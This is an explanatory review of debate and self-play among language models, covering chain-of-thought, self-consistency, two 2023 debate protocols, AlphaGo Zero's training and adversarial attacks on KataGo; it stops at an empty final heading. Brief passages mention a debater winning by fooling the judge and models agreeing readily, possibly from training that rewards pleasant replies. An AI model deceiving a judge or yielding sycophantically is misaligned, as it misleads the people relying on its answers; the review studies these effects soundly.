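# Debate and self-play between language models: when they improve answers, what they cost and how they spread errors

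## Language-model agents and the case for setting them against each other

Multi-agent debate is a way of getting answers from large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, and revise or argue over one or more rounds. Self-play is a way of training a model, which improves by playing against copies of itself or by attempting tasks that a copy has set. Both methods rest on the idea that opposition exposes mistakes that a system working alone would miss. Debate uses opposition to revise an answer after a question is asked, whereas self-play uses it to change the model during training. The early case for debate drew on both methods.

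### How a model produces an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "highest", for instance, may split into "high" and "est". From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks one of them and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, set out. For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the upright bar read as "given", it is

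$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b).$$

A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is. At temperature 0 the procedure always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. At 1 it follows the model's own probabilities, and above 1 it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%. A temperature of 0.5 raises "yes" to about 69% and lowers "no" to about 31%, while a temperature of 2 brings them to about 55% and 45%.

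This is why a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found such differences even on a multiple-choice test, where each answer was a single letter. An early difference tends to grow, because each chosen token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next. Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove all variation in practice. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces some of what remains to small fluctuations in the computation, which can reverse the order of two tokens with similar probabilities. Answers from two copies of one model are therefore two draws from nearly the same distribution. The copies may well disagree, but unless their prompts differ, neither has information that the other lacks.

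An LLM agent is a language model prompted to pursue a task, alone or with tools, memory and other agents. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", the ordinary program code that builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls any tools and keeps track of what has happened. In work on problem-solving, the agents are often fairly simple. According to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025), they exchange only text, and only some have tools such as a web browser or a Python interpreter. The only difference between a critic and a judge may be a few lines of instructions.

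The harness matters because the model keeps nothing between calls. An earlier answer can affect a later one only if the harness copies it into the next prompt, which must fit into the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. Examples and arguments in that window can change the answer a good deal, but they don't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. So a debate at run time, when someone is using the model, unlike training, doesn't affect answers to later questions once the transcript is gone.

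### Getting more out of a single model

Researchers have compared debate with other ways of improving an answer at run time that use less compute, using a small set of tests. GSM8K consists of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that take several steps to solve. MMLU asks multiple-choice exam questions from many academic and professional subjects. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, for example whether someone who wants to be where the people are should go to a populated area, a desert or a roadblock. These tests are now dated. GPT-3 solved around 15% of GSM8K when the benchmark appeared. Van Duijn and colleagues report that leading models now score above 85 to 90% on MMLU, close to the ceiling. Gains measured on these tests in 2022 and 2023 came from much weaker models than those in use today.

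The simplest technique is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out its working before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked solutions into the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution shows 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 instead of just giving 11. With such examples, the largest models more than doubled their scores on GSM8K.

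Two control experiments in the same paper tested why written reasoning helps. In one, the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning and did about as well as with no reasoning, so the extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. In the other, it wrote the reasoning after the answer, and the result was the same. The improvement seems to come from meaningful text that comes before the answer and shapes the tokens that follow. Debate relies on the same effect, except that some of the text comes from another agent.

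Chains of thought also contained errors for a critic to find. Wei and colleagues read 50 in which the model LaMDA 137B reached a wrong answer. In 46% of them, the reasoning was almost right, apart from a slip such as a calculator error or one missing step. The other 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, and it is less clear that a second copy of the same model would correct those.

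Self-consistency makes use of the randomness of sampling. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, threw away the reasoning and took the most common final answer. With $m$ samples and final answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$, the method returns

$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

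where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each sample that ended in answer $a$. Their hypothesis was that correct lines of reasoning, however different, meet at one answer, whereas mistakes scatter. If 16 of the 40 samples are right and the other 24 spread evenly over six wrong answers, the vote is right, although most of the samples are wrong. If 20 of those 24 share the same mistake, the vote is wrong.

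With Google's PaLM 540B model, self-consistency raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% for a single greedy answer to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. Self-consistency needs no training and no communication between samples, but a program must be able to tell when two answers are the same. In these tests it used forty generations, while the baseline used one. Any other method that calls the model many times should be compared with it.

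In self-reflection, the model instead criticizes and revises its own answer, perhaps several times. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used a puzzle about two circles to show how this can fail. Circle A, which has a third of the radius of circle B, rolls once around the outside of B without slipping, and the model must work out how many times A revolves. Dividing one circumference by the other gives 3, but the right answer is 4, because the centre of A travels around a circle whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The model first answered 3. When asked to reflect, it said that it had understood the problem and used the correct formula for a circumference, and it answered 3 again.

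Liang and colleagues named this failure "Degeneration-of-Thought", in which an agent that has become confident in an answer produces no new ideas by reflecting further, even if the answer is wrong. When they made models reflect for five rounds, the models seldom disagreed with their response from the previous round. Liang and colleagues suggested three causes: biased or distorted thinking learned from the training data, resistance to change, and a lack of outside feedback.

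Self-reflection scored poorly in this period. On 200 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions, Liang and colleagues found that it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 26.0% to 27.5%, while self-consistency raised it to 29.5%. Du, Li and colleagues tested self-reflection on a similar model in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on simple arithmetic but fell from 77.0% to 75.0% on GSM8K and from 63.9% to 57.7% on MMLU. Each of these figures is based on a hundred questions and has an error margin of four or five points, so the declines may be noise. Still, these results don't show a dependable gain from a model checking itself, which left a reason to try adding a second agent.

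### The argument from opposition

*The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, September 2023), a broad survey from Fudan University, briefly makes the case for debate. It divides the ways agents work together into cooperative and adversarial interaction, and discusses adversarial interaction under the heading "Adversarial Interaction for Advancement".

They pointed out that competition had already produced strong agents outside language, such as AlphaGo Zero, a program that became very good at Go by playing against itself. Competition, argument and debate, they wrote, can likewise bring about change among language-model agents. In their account, when agents argue in a state of "tit for tat", each receives substantial outside feedback that corrects its "distorted thoughts". (Tit for tat here is an instruction to answer each opposing argument with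 a counter-argument, not the strategy of the same name in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.) They concluded that adversarial systems suit tasks that call for high-quality responses and accurate decisions.

The middle of this argument follows Liang and colleagues closely, including in its wording. They argue that self-reflection fails when an agent's thinking is distorted and nobody contradicts it, which is also their reason for giving it an opponent. In the circle puzzle, the opponent supplied the missing extra turn that A makes by going around B. Xi and colleagues also cited Du and colleagues, whose agents revise their solutions after seeing those of their peers, and ChatEval, a team of agents that debate the quality of a text. According to the survey, ChatEval judges text about as well as human evaluators.

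The step from Go to debate is the weak one, because AlphaGo Zero's self-play was training, while the debate happens at run time. Self-play changed the program's weights, so the improvement carried over to the next game. During a debate the models' weights stay fixed, and any improvement lasts only as long as the transcript. The success of self-play in Go therefore suggests at most that training on debates might improve a model, and is not evidence that a debate will improve an answer.

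The second idea, self-play in training, is older than the survey, and the analogy properly belongs to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a form of self-play in training. Both agents start out random, so each needs only to beat a random opponent at first. As one gets stronger, the other faces a harder task and must improve too. Du and colleagues connected the two settings by suggesting that transcripts of run-time debates could be used to train the original model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives self-play in training its own heading, again invokes AlphaGo Zero, and notes that system builders now use self-play mainly to generate data for weaker models.

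The run-time half of the argument needs its own support. It treats feedback from another agent as external, but if both agents are copies of one model, the feedback still comes from that model. Liang and colleagues traced distorted thinking partly to the training data, which copies share. An opponent can be expected to help where mistakes vary from one sample to the next, or where a different prompt leads to a different line of thought. It is much less clear why an opponent should help with a mistake that every copy makes. An argument can also move an agent from the right answer to a wrong one, and the survey's account of the mechanism does not explain why corrections should happen more often.

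Xi and colleagues did not oversell the method. They wrote that it depends on the strength of the underlying models, recommended bringing in human guides where agents fall short, and listed three weaknesses:

- In a long debate, the model's limited context cannot take in the entire input.
- With several agents, the amount of computation rises significantly.
- The agents may converge on an incorrect answer of which all of them are firmly convinced.

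They credited the last of these to Du and colleagues, who had reported versions of all three. Du and colleagues observed that models in long debates typically attended only to the most recent responses, and expected longer context windows or summaries to ease the problem. They also found that debates usually ended in agreement, but not necessarily on the right answer, and that the models would confidently affirm a wrong one. All three weaknesses arise at run time, and the cost in particular recurs with every question, whereas a model trained through self-play can afterwards answer alone.

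The third weakness is the most serious because it undermines the case for debate itself. More memory and computing power would relieve the first two, but if exchanging arguments can leave every agent sure of a falsehood, then the feedback meant to correct distorted thinking can also spread it. Xi and colleagues reported a similar problem among cooperating agents. In MetaGPT, a system in which agents develop software together, frequent interaction without suitable rules could amplify small hallucinations (false statements produced by the model) indefinitely.

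Later reviewers have repeated this explanation but added little evidence for it. Tillmann reported that researchers mainly attribute the gains of multi-agent systems to the agents' different perspectives and their feedback to each other, but said that both are hard to measure. It is unclear, for example, what counts as good feedback.

The survey does not compare debate with majority voting, which would help show whether feedback between agents improves accuracy. Xi and colleagues mention voting only among the cooperative methods, commenting that few researchers had built it into multi-agent systems. A vote among independent samples already benefits from several attempts at a question, without any agent reading the others' answers. If debate does no better than such a vote for the same amount of computation, then the feedback, which is central to the argument for debate, adds nothing to accuracy.

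## What self-play did in AlphaGo Zero, and what language lacks

Xi and colleagues cited AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, as an example of what competition can produce. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) explains how the program learned. Playing against itself was one part of a longer procedure, and a debate between language models lacks most of the other parts.

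In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. The game has no element of chance, and the only reward is the win or loss at the end (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). AlphaGo Lee, which learned first from games between human experts, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started with random weights and the rules of the game.

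### The training loop

A neural network with weights $\theta$ takes in a board position $s$, including its recent history, and computes two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s).$$

The list $p$ contains a probability for every possible move. The number $v$ is a prediction of the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Neither is useful while the network's weights are random.

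Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how the game might continue. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and works its way down the tree of continuations, at every step choosing the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}.$$

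Here $Q$ is the average forecast from earlier simulations that passed through the move, $P$ is the probability that the network first gave the move, and $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through it. The sum runs over all moves $b$ in the position, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have led to good forecasts so far, and the second favours moves that the network gave a high probability but few simulations have explored. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the forecast to the average for every move on the path there.

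The visit counts then give a new list of move probabilities, $\pi$. If 1,120 of the 1,600 simulations went through one move, that move gets 70%, even if the network had given it 10%. These probabilities are usually much better than $p$, because the search has looked ahead. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program draws its moves at random according to $\pi$, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the most visited move.

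The same network plays both sides until both pass, one resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. The rules then determine the winner. For each position in the game, the program stores $\pi$ and a number $z$, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

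The first term penalizes a wrong forecast. If $v$ was 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term, the cross-entropy, penalizes move probabilities that differ from those of the search. ($\pi^{\top}\log p$ is the sum of each probability in $\pi$ multiplied by the logarithm of the matching one in $p$.) If the search gives two moves 70% and 30% while the network gave them 40% and 60%, the term is about 0.79. It falls to its minimum of 0.61 when the network also gives 70% and 30%. The last term, with $c$ set to 0.0001, discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from just memorizing its games.

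So the network learned to predict immediately what the search had needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search started from that better prediction. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced that one only if it won more than 55% of them. The winner generated the next 25,000 self-play games.

### How strong it became

The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours, using 4 of Google's TPU chips to AlphaGo Lee's 48. A second run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same algorithm but had started from human games and relied on handcrafted features.

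Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. This comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the opponent and how much from the search. Two older Go programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, also learned from self-play but reached only a weak amateur level, though they used far simpler methods.

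AlphaGo Zero still relied heavily on search after training. With search, it rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 75%. The same network without search, always playing its most probable move, rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015.

### Which of the conditions a debate meets

Silver and colleagues wrote that their approach applies most directly to "zero-sum games of perfect information", in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both can see the full state of the game. Self-play in AlphaGo Zero worked because of six features of the set-up, and a run-time debate clearly has only one of them.

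| Condition | AlphaGo Zero | Debate at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Every move is legal or illegal, with a known result | Any sentence is allowed, true or false |
| Objective winner | The final board settles it | Agreement, a vote or a judge settles it |
| Zero-sum game | One side's win is the other's loss | Usually no stakes at all |
| Opponent of matching strength | The same network plays both sides | Met when copies of one model debate |
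| Search that improves on the raw network | A gain of 2,130 Elo points | Unsettled |
| Weight updates | Continual | None |

The most damaging gap is probably the lack of a winner. A Go program may misjudge a position, but the game still ends with a score that does not depend on either player's opinion. When two models argue about a historical fact, nothing outside them decides who is right. Tests such as GSM8K have an answer key, but researchers use it to grade the debate afterwards. If the agents could consult it, they would not need to debate. Programming and formal mathematics are closer to Go, since a computer can run the code or reject an invalid step in a proof. Such a verifier restores the first two conditions, and much of the later work on self-play with language models depends on one.

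Stakes are easier to imitate. An agent that is only told to argue tit for tat gains nothing by being right. The debate game of Irving, Christiano and Amodei is zero-sum because a judge picks a winner, but a debater can also win by fooling the judge.

A single tree search during a game is the closest thing in AlphaGo Zero to a run-time debate. Both use extra computation to get a better answer from fixed weights. But the search follows the rules exactly and averages forecasts from later positions, some of which are finished games. A debater gets only a second opinion on the same question, and experiments on debate are needed to tell whether that improves the answer.

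By contrast, self-play seems to work without perfect information. According to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), a program called Ataraxos beat a four-time world champion at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, by 15 games to 1 with four draws. It had played 163 million games against itself. But Stratego, like Go, has exact rules and an undisputed winner.

### Strategies that beat each other in a circle

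Self-play can go wrong even when a game meets all of these conditions. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner trained only to beat its previous version moves from rock to paper to scissors and then back to rock, winning every time without getting better. Self-play avoids this cycle if the game is transitive, meaning that whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are partly transitive. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest among mediocre players. It narrows again towards perfect play because skill matters more than style there.

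They proved that the circles can be enormous. Each strategy in a set is given a number, which it spells out in its opening moves while reading its opponent's number from the replies. Both then look up in a shared table which of them is to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a circle in which each strategy beats the next. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies. In Go, where each player can use half the board for the message, there is a circle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are artificial and weak, so the proof establishes that the wide middle exists but gives little information about how experts play.

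In a fully transitive game, plain self-play against one opponent is enough to keep improving. In other games, the learner needs a population of opponents that covers the styles found at its level. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this by sampling roughly 1,000 players for each of several games, including Go on a 3-by-3 board. They repeatedly replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through strategies, while those above a critical size reached the best strategies in almost every case. Good search and a well-designed network also help, because they start the learner at a higher level, where there are fewer styles to cover. That would explain why AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly with a single opponent, without oscillating.

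### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a superhuman Go program can lose to a weaker player. If the top were narrow at that level of play, such losses should be rare. They trained an attacker to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains much as AlphaGo Zero did. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

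The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Lan, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that this worked only under an unusual scoring rule. A hand-written rule about passing stopped the attack. The researchers who trained the first attacker then trained a second, to which the objection does not apply. It lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. (Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring; the name does not refer to circles of strategies.) KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

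KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans when it runs 4,096 simulations per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3% of its games to this attacker. It still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million simulations per move, which can take over an hour. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

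Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that Go becomes mostly transitive at high skill. It counts against a strict version of the claim, in which every stronger strategy beats every weaker one. But Czarnecki and colleagues also gave a looser version, in which a stronger group only has to do at least as well as a weaker one overall, so it allows individual upsets.

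The attack shows a fairly general limit of self-play. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training tests a strategy only against the opponents that the training itself produces, and success against those doesn't guarantee success against others. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research group FAR.AI, suggests that ring-shaped groups are so rare in self-play that the network has too few examples to learn from. An opponent that misjudges rings in the same way is also unlikely to punish the mistake. Matching strength is the one condition that debate between copies clearly meets, but using copies to meet it makes shared mistakes harder to expose.

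### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the repaired networks. One beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even though KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another exposed an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing.

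They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The final defender beat all earlier attackers, but a ninth attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 simulations. A new attacker, trained with under 5% of the computation used to train the defender, won 81% at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The transformer lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the ring attack.

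That last result rules out the old network design as the sole cause and leaves self-play as a likely one, though Tseng and colleagues could not exclude a weakness of deep learning in general. The problem seems to persist. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that the Go champion Ke Jie claimed in an August 2026 livestream that people can still beat the best programs by playing deliberately messy, foolish-looking moves, though a livestream remark is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

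In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose finding varied attacks faster, or training a system against a population of different strategies instead of a single copy of itself.

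## How debate works, and how much disagreement it needs

Two protocols from May 2023 shaped much of the later work on debate between language models. In Du and colleagues' protocol, copies of a model disagree only where their first answers differ. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, one debater is told to oppose the other, and a judge chooses the answer. Both groups reported that debate beat a single model and that the amount of disagreement mattered. Later researchers have tried to work out how much disagreement is useful.

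### Copies that read and revise

The protocol of Du and colleagues needs only text. The harness sends the question to every agent, then pastes the other agents' answers into each agent's next prompt and asks for an updated answer. It repeats this exchange for a set number of rounds. All agents get the same instructions, and none acts as judge. They usually end up agreeing, and their shared answer is the result.

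In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 175 − 35 = 140 rubies and 2 × 140 = 280 emeralds, so the chest holds 595 gems. Agent 2 found this total at once. Agent 1 called the number of rubies $x$ but wrote the number of emeralds as $2(x - 35)$, subtracting the 35 in the wrong place, and got a total of $3x + 105$. It then overlooked that the number of diamonds fixes $x$, settled on $x = 40$ by trial and error, and answered 225.

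In the second round, each agent read the other's solution. Agent 1 adopted the correct number of rubies but still subtracted 35 emeralds, which gave 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 emeralds and 560 gems. Agent 2 kept its answer of 595, and after one more exchange Agent 1 gave the same answer. A vote could not have settled this question, with one agent right and the other wrong. But Agent 1's final change is harder to interpret, because it wrote that it agreed with the agent who had found 595 without redoing the calculation, and it could have written much the same about a wrong answer.

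A question from MMLU shows a correct minority winning. Someone writes positive integers on the six faces of a cube and labels each corner with the product of the three faces that meet there. The labels add up to 1001, and the question asks for the sum of the faces. If the pairs of opposite faces are $a$ and $b$, $c$ and $d$, and $e$ and $f$, the eight products add up to

$$(a + b)(c + d)(e + f) = 1001 = 7 \times 11 \times 13.$$

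Each bracket is at least 2, so the brackets must be 7, 11 and 13, and the faces add up to 31. At first, three agents' answers were 18, 1001 and 31. After one exchange, all three answered 31.

Debate can also end in an answer that no agent started with. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, debate how long a 200 GB download would take at 2 GB per minute if the computer restarted for 20 minutes after 40% of the download, which then had to begin again. The right answer is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT first said 120 and Bard said 100, but after reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT answered 160. A vote between the first answers could not have produced 160. Bard's mistaken solution may not have helped, though, because ChatGPT also had a second try at the problem.

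### What three agents gained

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three agents and two rounds, using the version of GPT-3.5 then available through ChatGPT.

| Task | One agent | Vote among three | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with six numbers (% right) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K (% right) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Quality of a chess move (score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
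| Biographies (% of facts) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | not tested | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
| MMLU (% right) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | not tested | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legality of a chess move (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | not tested | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

On GSM8K, debate beat the vote by 4 points, about the margin of error for either figure, so a hundred problems are too few to show which method is better. The 13-point lead on arithmetic is much more convincing. But debate used more computation in both comparisons. The vote needed three generations, one per agent, while debate needed at least six because every agent answered at least twice. Some of debate's lead may come from this extra computation, and only a comparison with equal computation can rule that out.

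Du and colleagues did not include a vote in the three tests of factual accuracy because, they explained, individual responses are hard to compare. This is true of the biographies, which described 524 well-known computer scientists in bullet points, but every MMLU answer is a single letter, so a program could have counted them. ChatGPT scored the biographies by checking each one against a list of facts from Wikipedia, so invented details about anything not on the list went unnoticed.

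In further tests on arithmetic, accuracy rose with each added agent, and with each added round up to the fourth. With five or more agents, the full answers no longer fit into the context window, so ChatGPT summarized them first. In a separate test, summaries improved the results. Telling the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised the MMLU score from 71.1% to 74.2%, a difference well within the error margin. On 20 GSM8K problems, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and a mixed team of both solved 17. This result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

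Later tests support the finding about agents better than the one about rounds. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 66.6% to 70.2% on MathVista, whose math problems come with pictures. Extra rounds made little difference, and accuracy on MATH fell slightly after the first few. Some agents corrected their errors in those rounds, while others gave up valid arguments for a misleading consensus.

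### Stubborn agents

Du and colleagues also compared two prompts for revising answers. The first requested an updated response based on the other agents' opinions. The second presented those opinions "as additional advice", which made each agent more likely to keep its own answer. Agents given the second prompt took longer to agree, but their final answers were better. With the first prompt, the models agreed fairly readily, perhaps because developers had trained them on human feedback, which tends to reward pleasant replies.

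The copies quickly agreed on questions they had first answered differently, but when they had all given the same answer, it was very hard to talk an agent out of it. When asked directly, the models expressed high confidence in their answers even where those answers differed. Du and colleagues therefore suggested using ease of persuasion to measure how sure a model really is. The difficulty of persuading agents that already agree also suggests a limit of debate, which is that they are least likely to give up a mistake they all share.

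### Two sides and a judge

Liang and colleagues assigned debaters opposing sides to prevent degeneration of thought, in which a confident model stops producing new ideas. An affirmative debater answers the question. A negative debater, whose prompt reads "You disagree with the affirmative side's points", then gives its own reasons and answer. Each debater reads everything that came before. After every round, a judge can end the debate if it decides the right answer has emerged. If the debate is still going after three rounds, the judge must pick an answer from the transcript.

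All three roles normally went to the same model at temperature 0, so the difference between the debaters had to come from their instructions.

In the rolling-circles puzzle, the affirmative side answered 3, and the negative side pointed out that the small circle makes an extra turn by travelling around the large one. (Similarly, a coin rolled once around another of the same size turns twice.) The judge chose 4.

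Another of their questions concerns Alice, who walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down again at 3. The affirmative side averaged the two speeds and answered 2. The negative side replied that nobody can average the speeds without knowing the distance. This objection was not quite right, because the length of the hill turns out not to matter, but it directed the debate to the correct formula. If the hill is $d$ metres long, Alice walks $2d$ metres in $d + d/3$ seconds, so her average speed is

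$$\frac{2d}{d + d/3} = 1.5 \text{ metres per second.}$$

Again the judge sided with the negative debater.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 37.0% of these 200 counter-intuitive questions correctly with debate and 29.5% with self-consistency. GPT-4 alone reached 51.0%, so switching to a better model helped far more than debating. With 200 questions, each figure has an error margin of about three points, so debate's lead over self-consistency is promising but not conclusive.

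The questions also favoured a debater who always objects, because Liang and colleagues collected problems whose obvious answer is usually wrong. GPT-3.5-Turbo's first answer was right only 26% of the time, so such a debater would be objecting to a mistake in about three cases out of four. On GSM8K, Du and colleagues' single agent was right 77% of the time, so the debater would usually be objecting to a correct answer. Liang and colleagues did find a gain on GSM8K, from 70.2% with chain-of-thought prompting to 73.8% with debate, but it was much smaller than the gain on the problems they had collected, and they did not compare it with a vote.

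The other main test was translating ambiguous Chinese sentences. One of these means that an army should destroy an enemy division, but its verb literally means "eat up". GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both wrote "Eat up an enemy division", and self-reflection did not correct it. In the debate, the affirmative side defended the literal version. The negative side argued that in a military context the verb means "eliminate", and after an undecided first round the judge agreed. Professional translators rated translations from 1 to 5. On sentences with such ambiguous words, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.14 alone, 3.43 with self-reflection and 3.78 with debate, while GPT-4 alone scored 3.41.

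### Which parts of the protocol mattered

Liang and colleagues then changed one part of the protocol at a time. They ran these ablations on translation, so the results may not hold for arithmetic.

Liang and colleagues first varied how strongly the debaters opposed each other, with instructions ranging from full consensus on every point to disagreement on every point. The standard prompt, between these extremes, told the debaters that they did not need to agree fully because the aim was to find the correct answer. Good translations required some opposition. However, when debaters were told to disagree on every point, they did so in 98.8% of cases and produced worse translations than under a more moderate instruction. Liang and colleagues suspected that such debaters focus on winning the argument instead of finding the correct answer.

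They called this mutual opposition "tit for tat". The term is also the name of a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the strategy famous with his computer tournaments. It cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, so a debater who followed it would agree with any opponent who had just agreed. The negative debater is instead told to disagree whatever the other side has said, and the debate has no payoffs.

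Adding debaters lowered the translations' average rating, from 3.69 with two debaters to 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read roughly a tenth of these debates and found that, as the transcripts grew, the debaters tended to forget one another's views and the judge had trouble extracting an answer. Du and colleagues, by contrast, reported gains from extra agents, but they had the agents answer in parallel and shortened the text with summaries when the group was large. The models of 2023 also handled long texts poorly, so the result for translation may not apply to current ones.

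Longer debates did not help either. The judge usually stopped the debate after one round and let it continue mainly for complicated sentences. When Liang and colleagues instead made every debate run for a fixed number of rounds, the automatic score was highest after the first round, but still lower than when the judge could choose when to stop.

The choice of debaters mattered more than the choice of judge. The translations scored 3.47 with GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters and the much weaker Vicuna-13b as judge. They scored 3.25 with the roles reversed, hardly better than the 3.20 they scored when Vicuna filled every role.

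With GPT-4 as both debaters and the judge, the judge also favoured the negative side, choosing it 124 times out of 200 and the affirmative side 67 times. When GPT-3.5-Turbo took the affirmative side against GPT-4, the GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4's answer by 136 to 52. When the debaters swapped sides, it still preferred GPT-4's answer, by 120 to 77, even though GPT-4 was now on the affirmative side, which usually lost. Liang and colleagues concluded that a judge favours its own model, but GPT-4 was also the stronger translator and may have been right more often. Separating the two explanations would require GPT-3.5-Turbo to judge the same pairs, and they report no such test.

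A judge seems most useful when there are only two debaters. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same debaters with and without a judge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 66.6% without a judge, about the same as one copy alone, and 71.1% with a judge. Three copies scored 72.1% without a judge and 72.8% with one. This is probably because a vote between two debaters who still disagree at the end is tied, while three can often reach a majority.

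### Adjusting the level of disagreement

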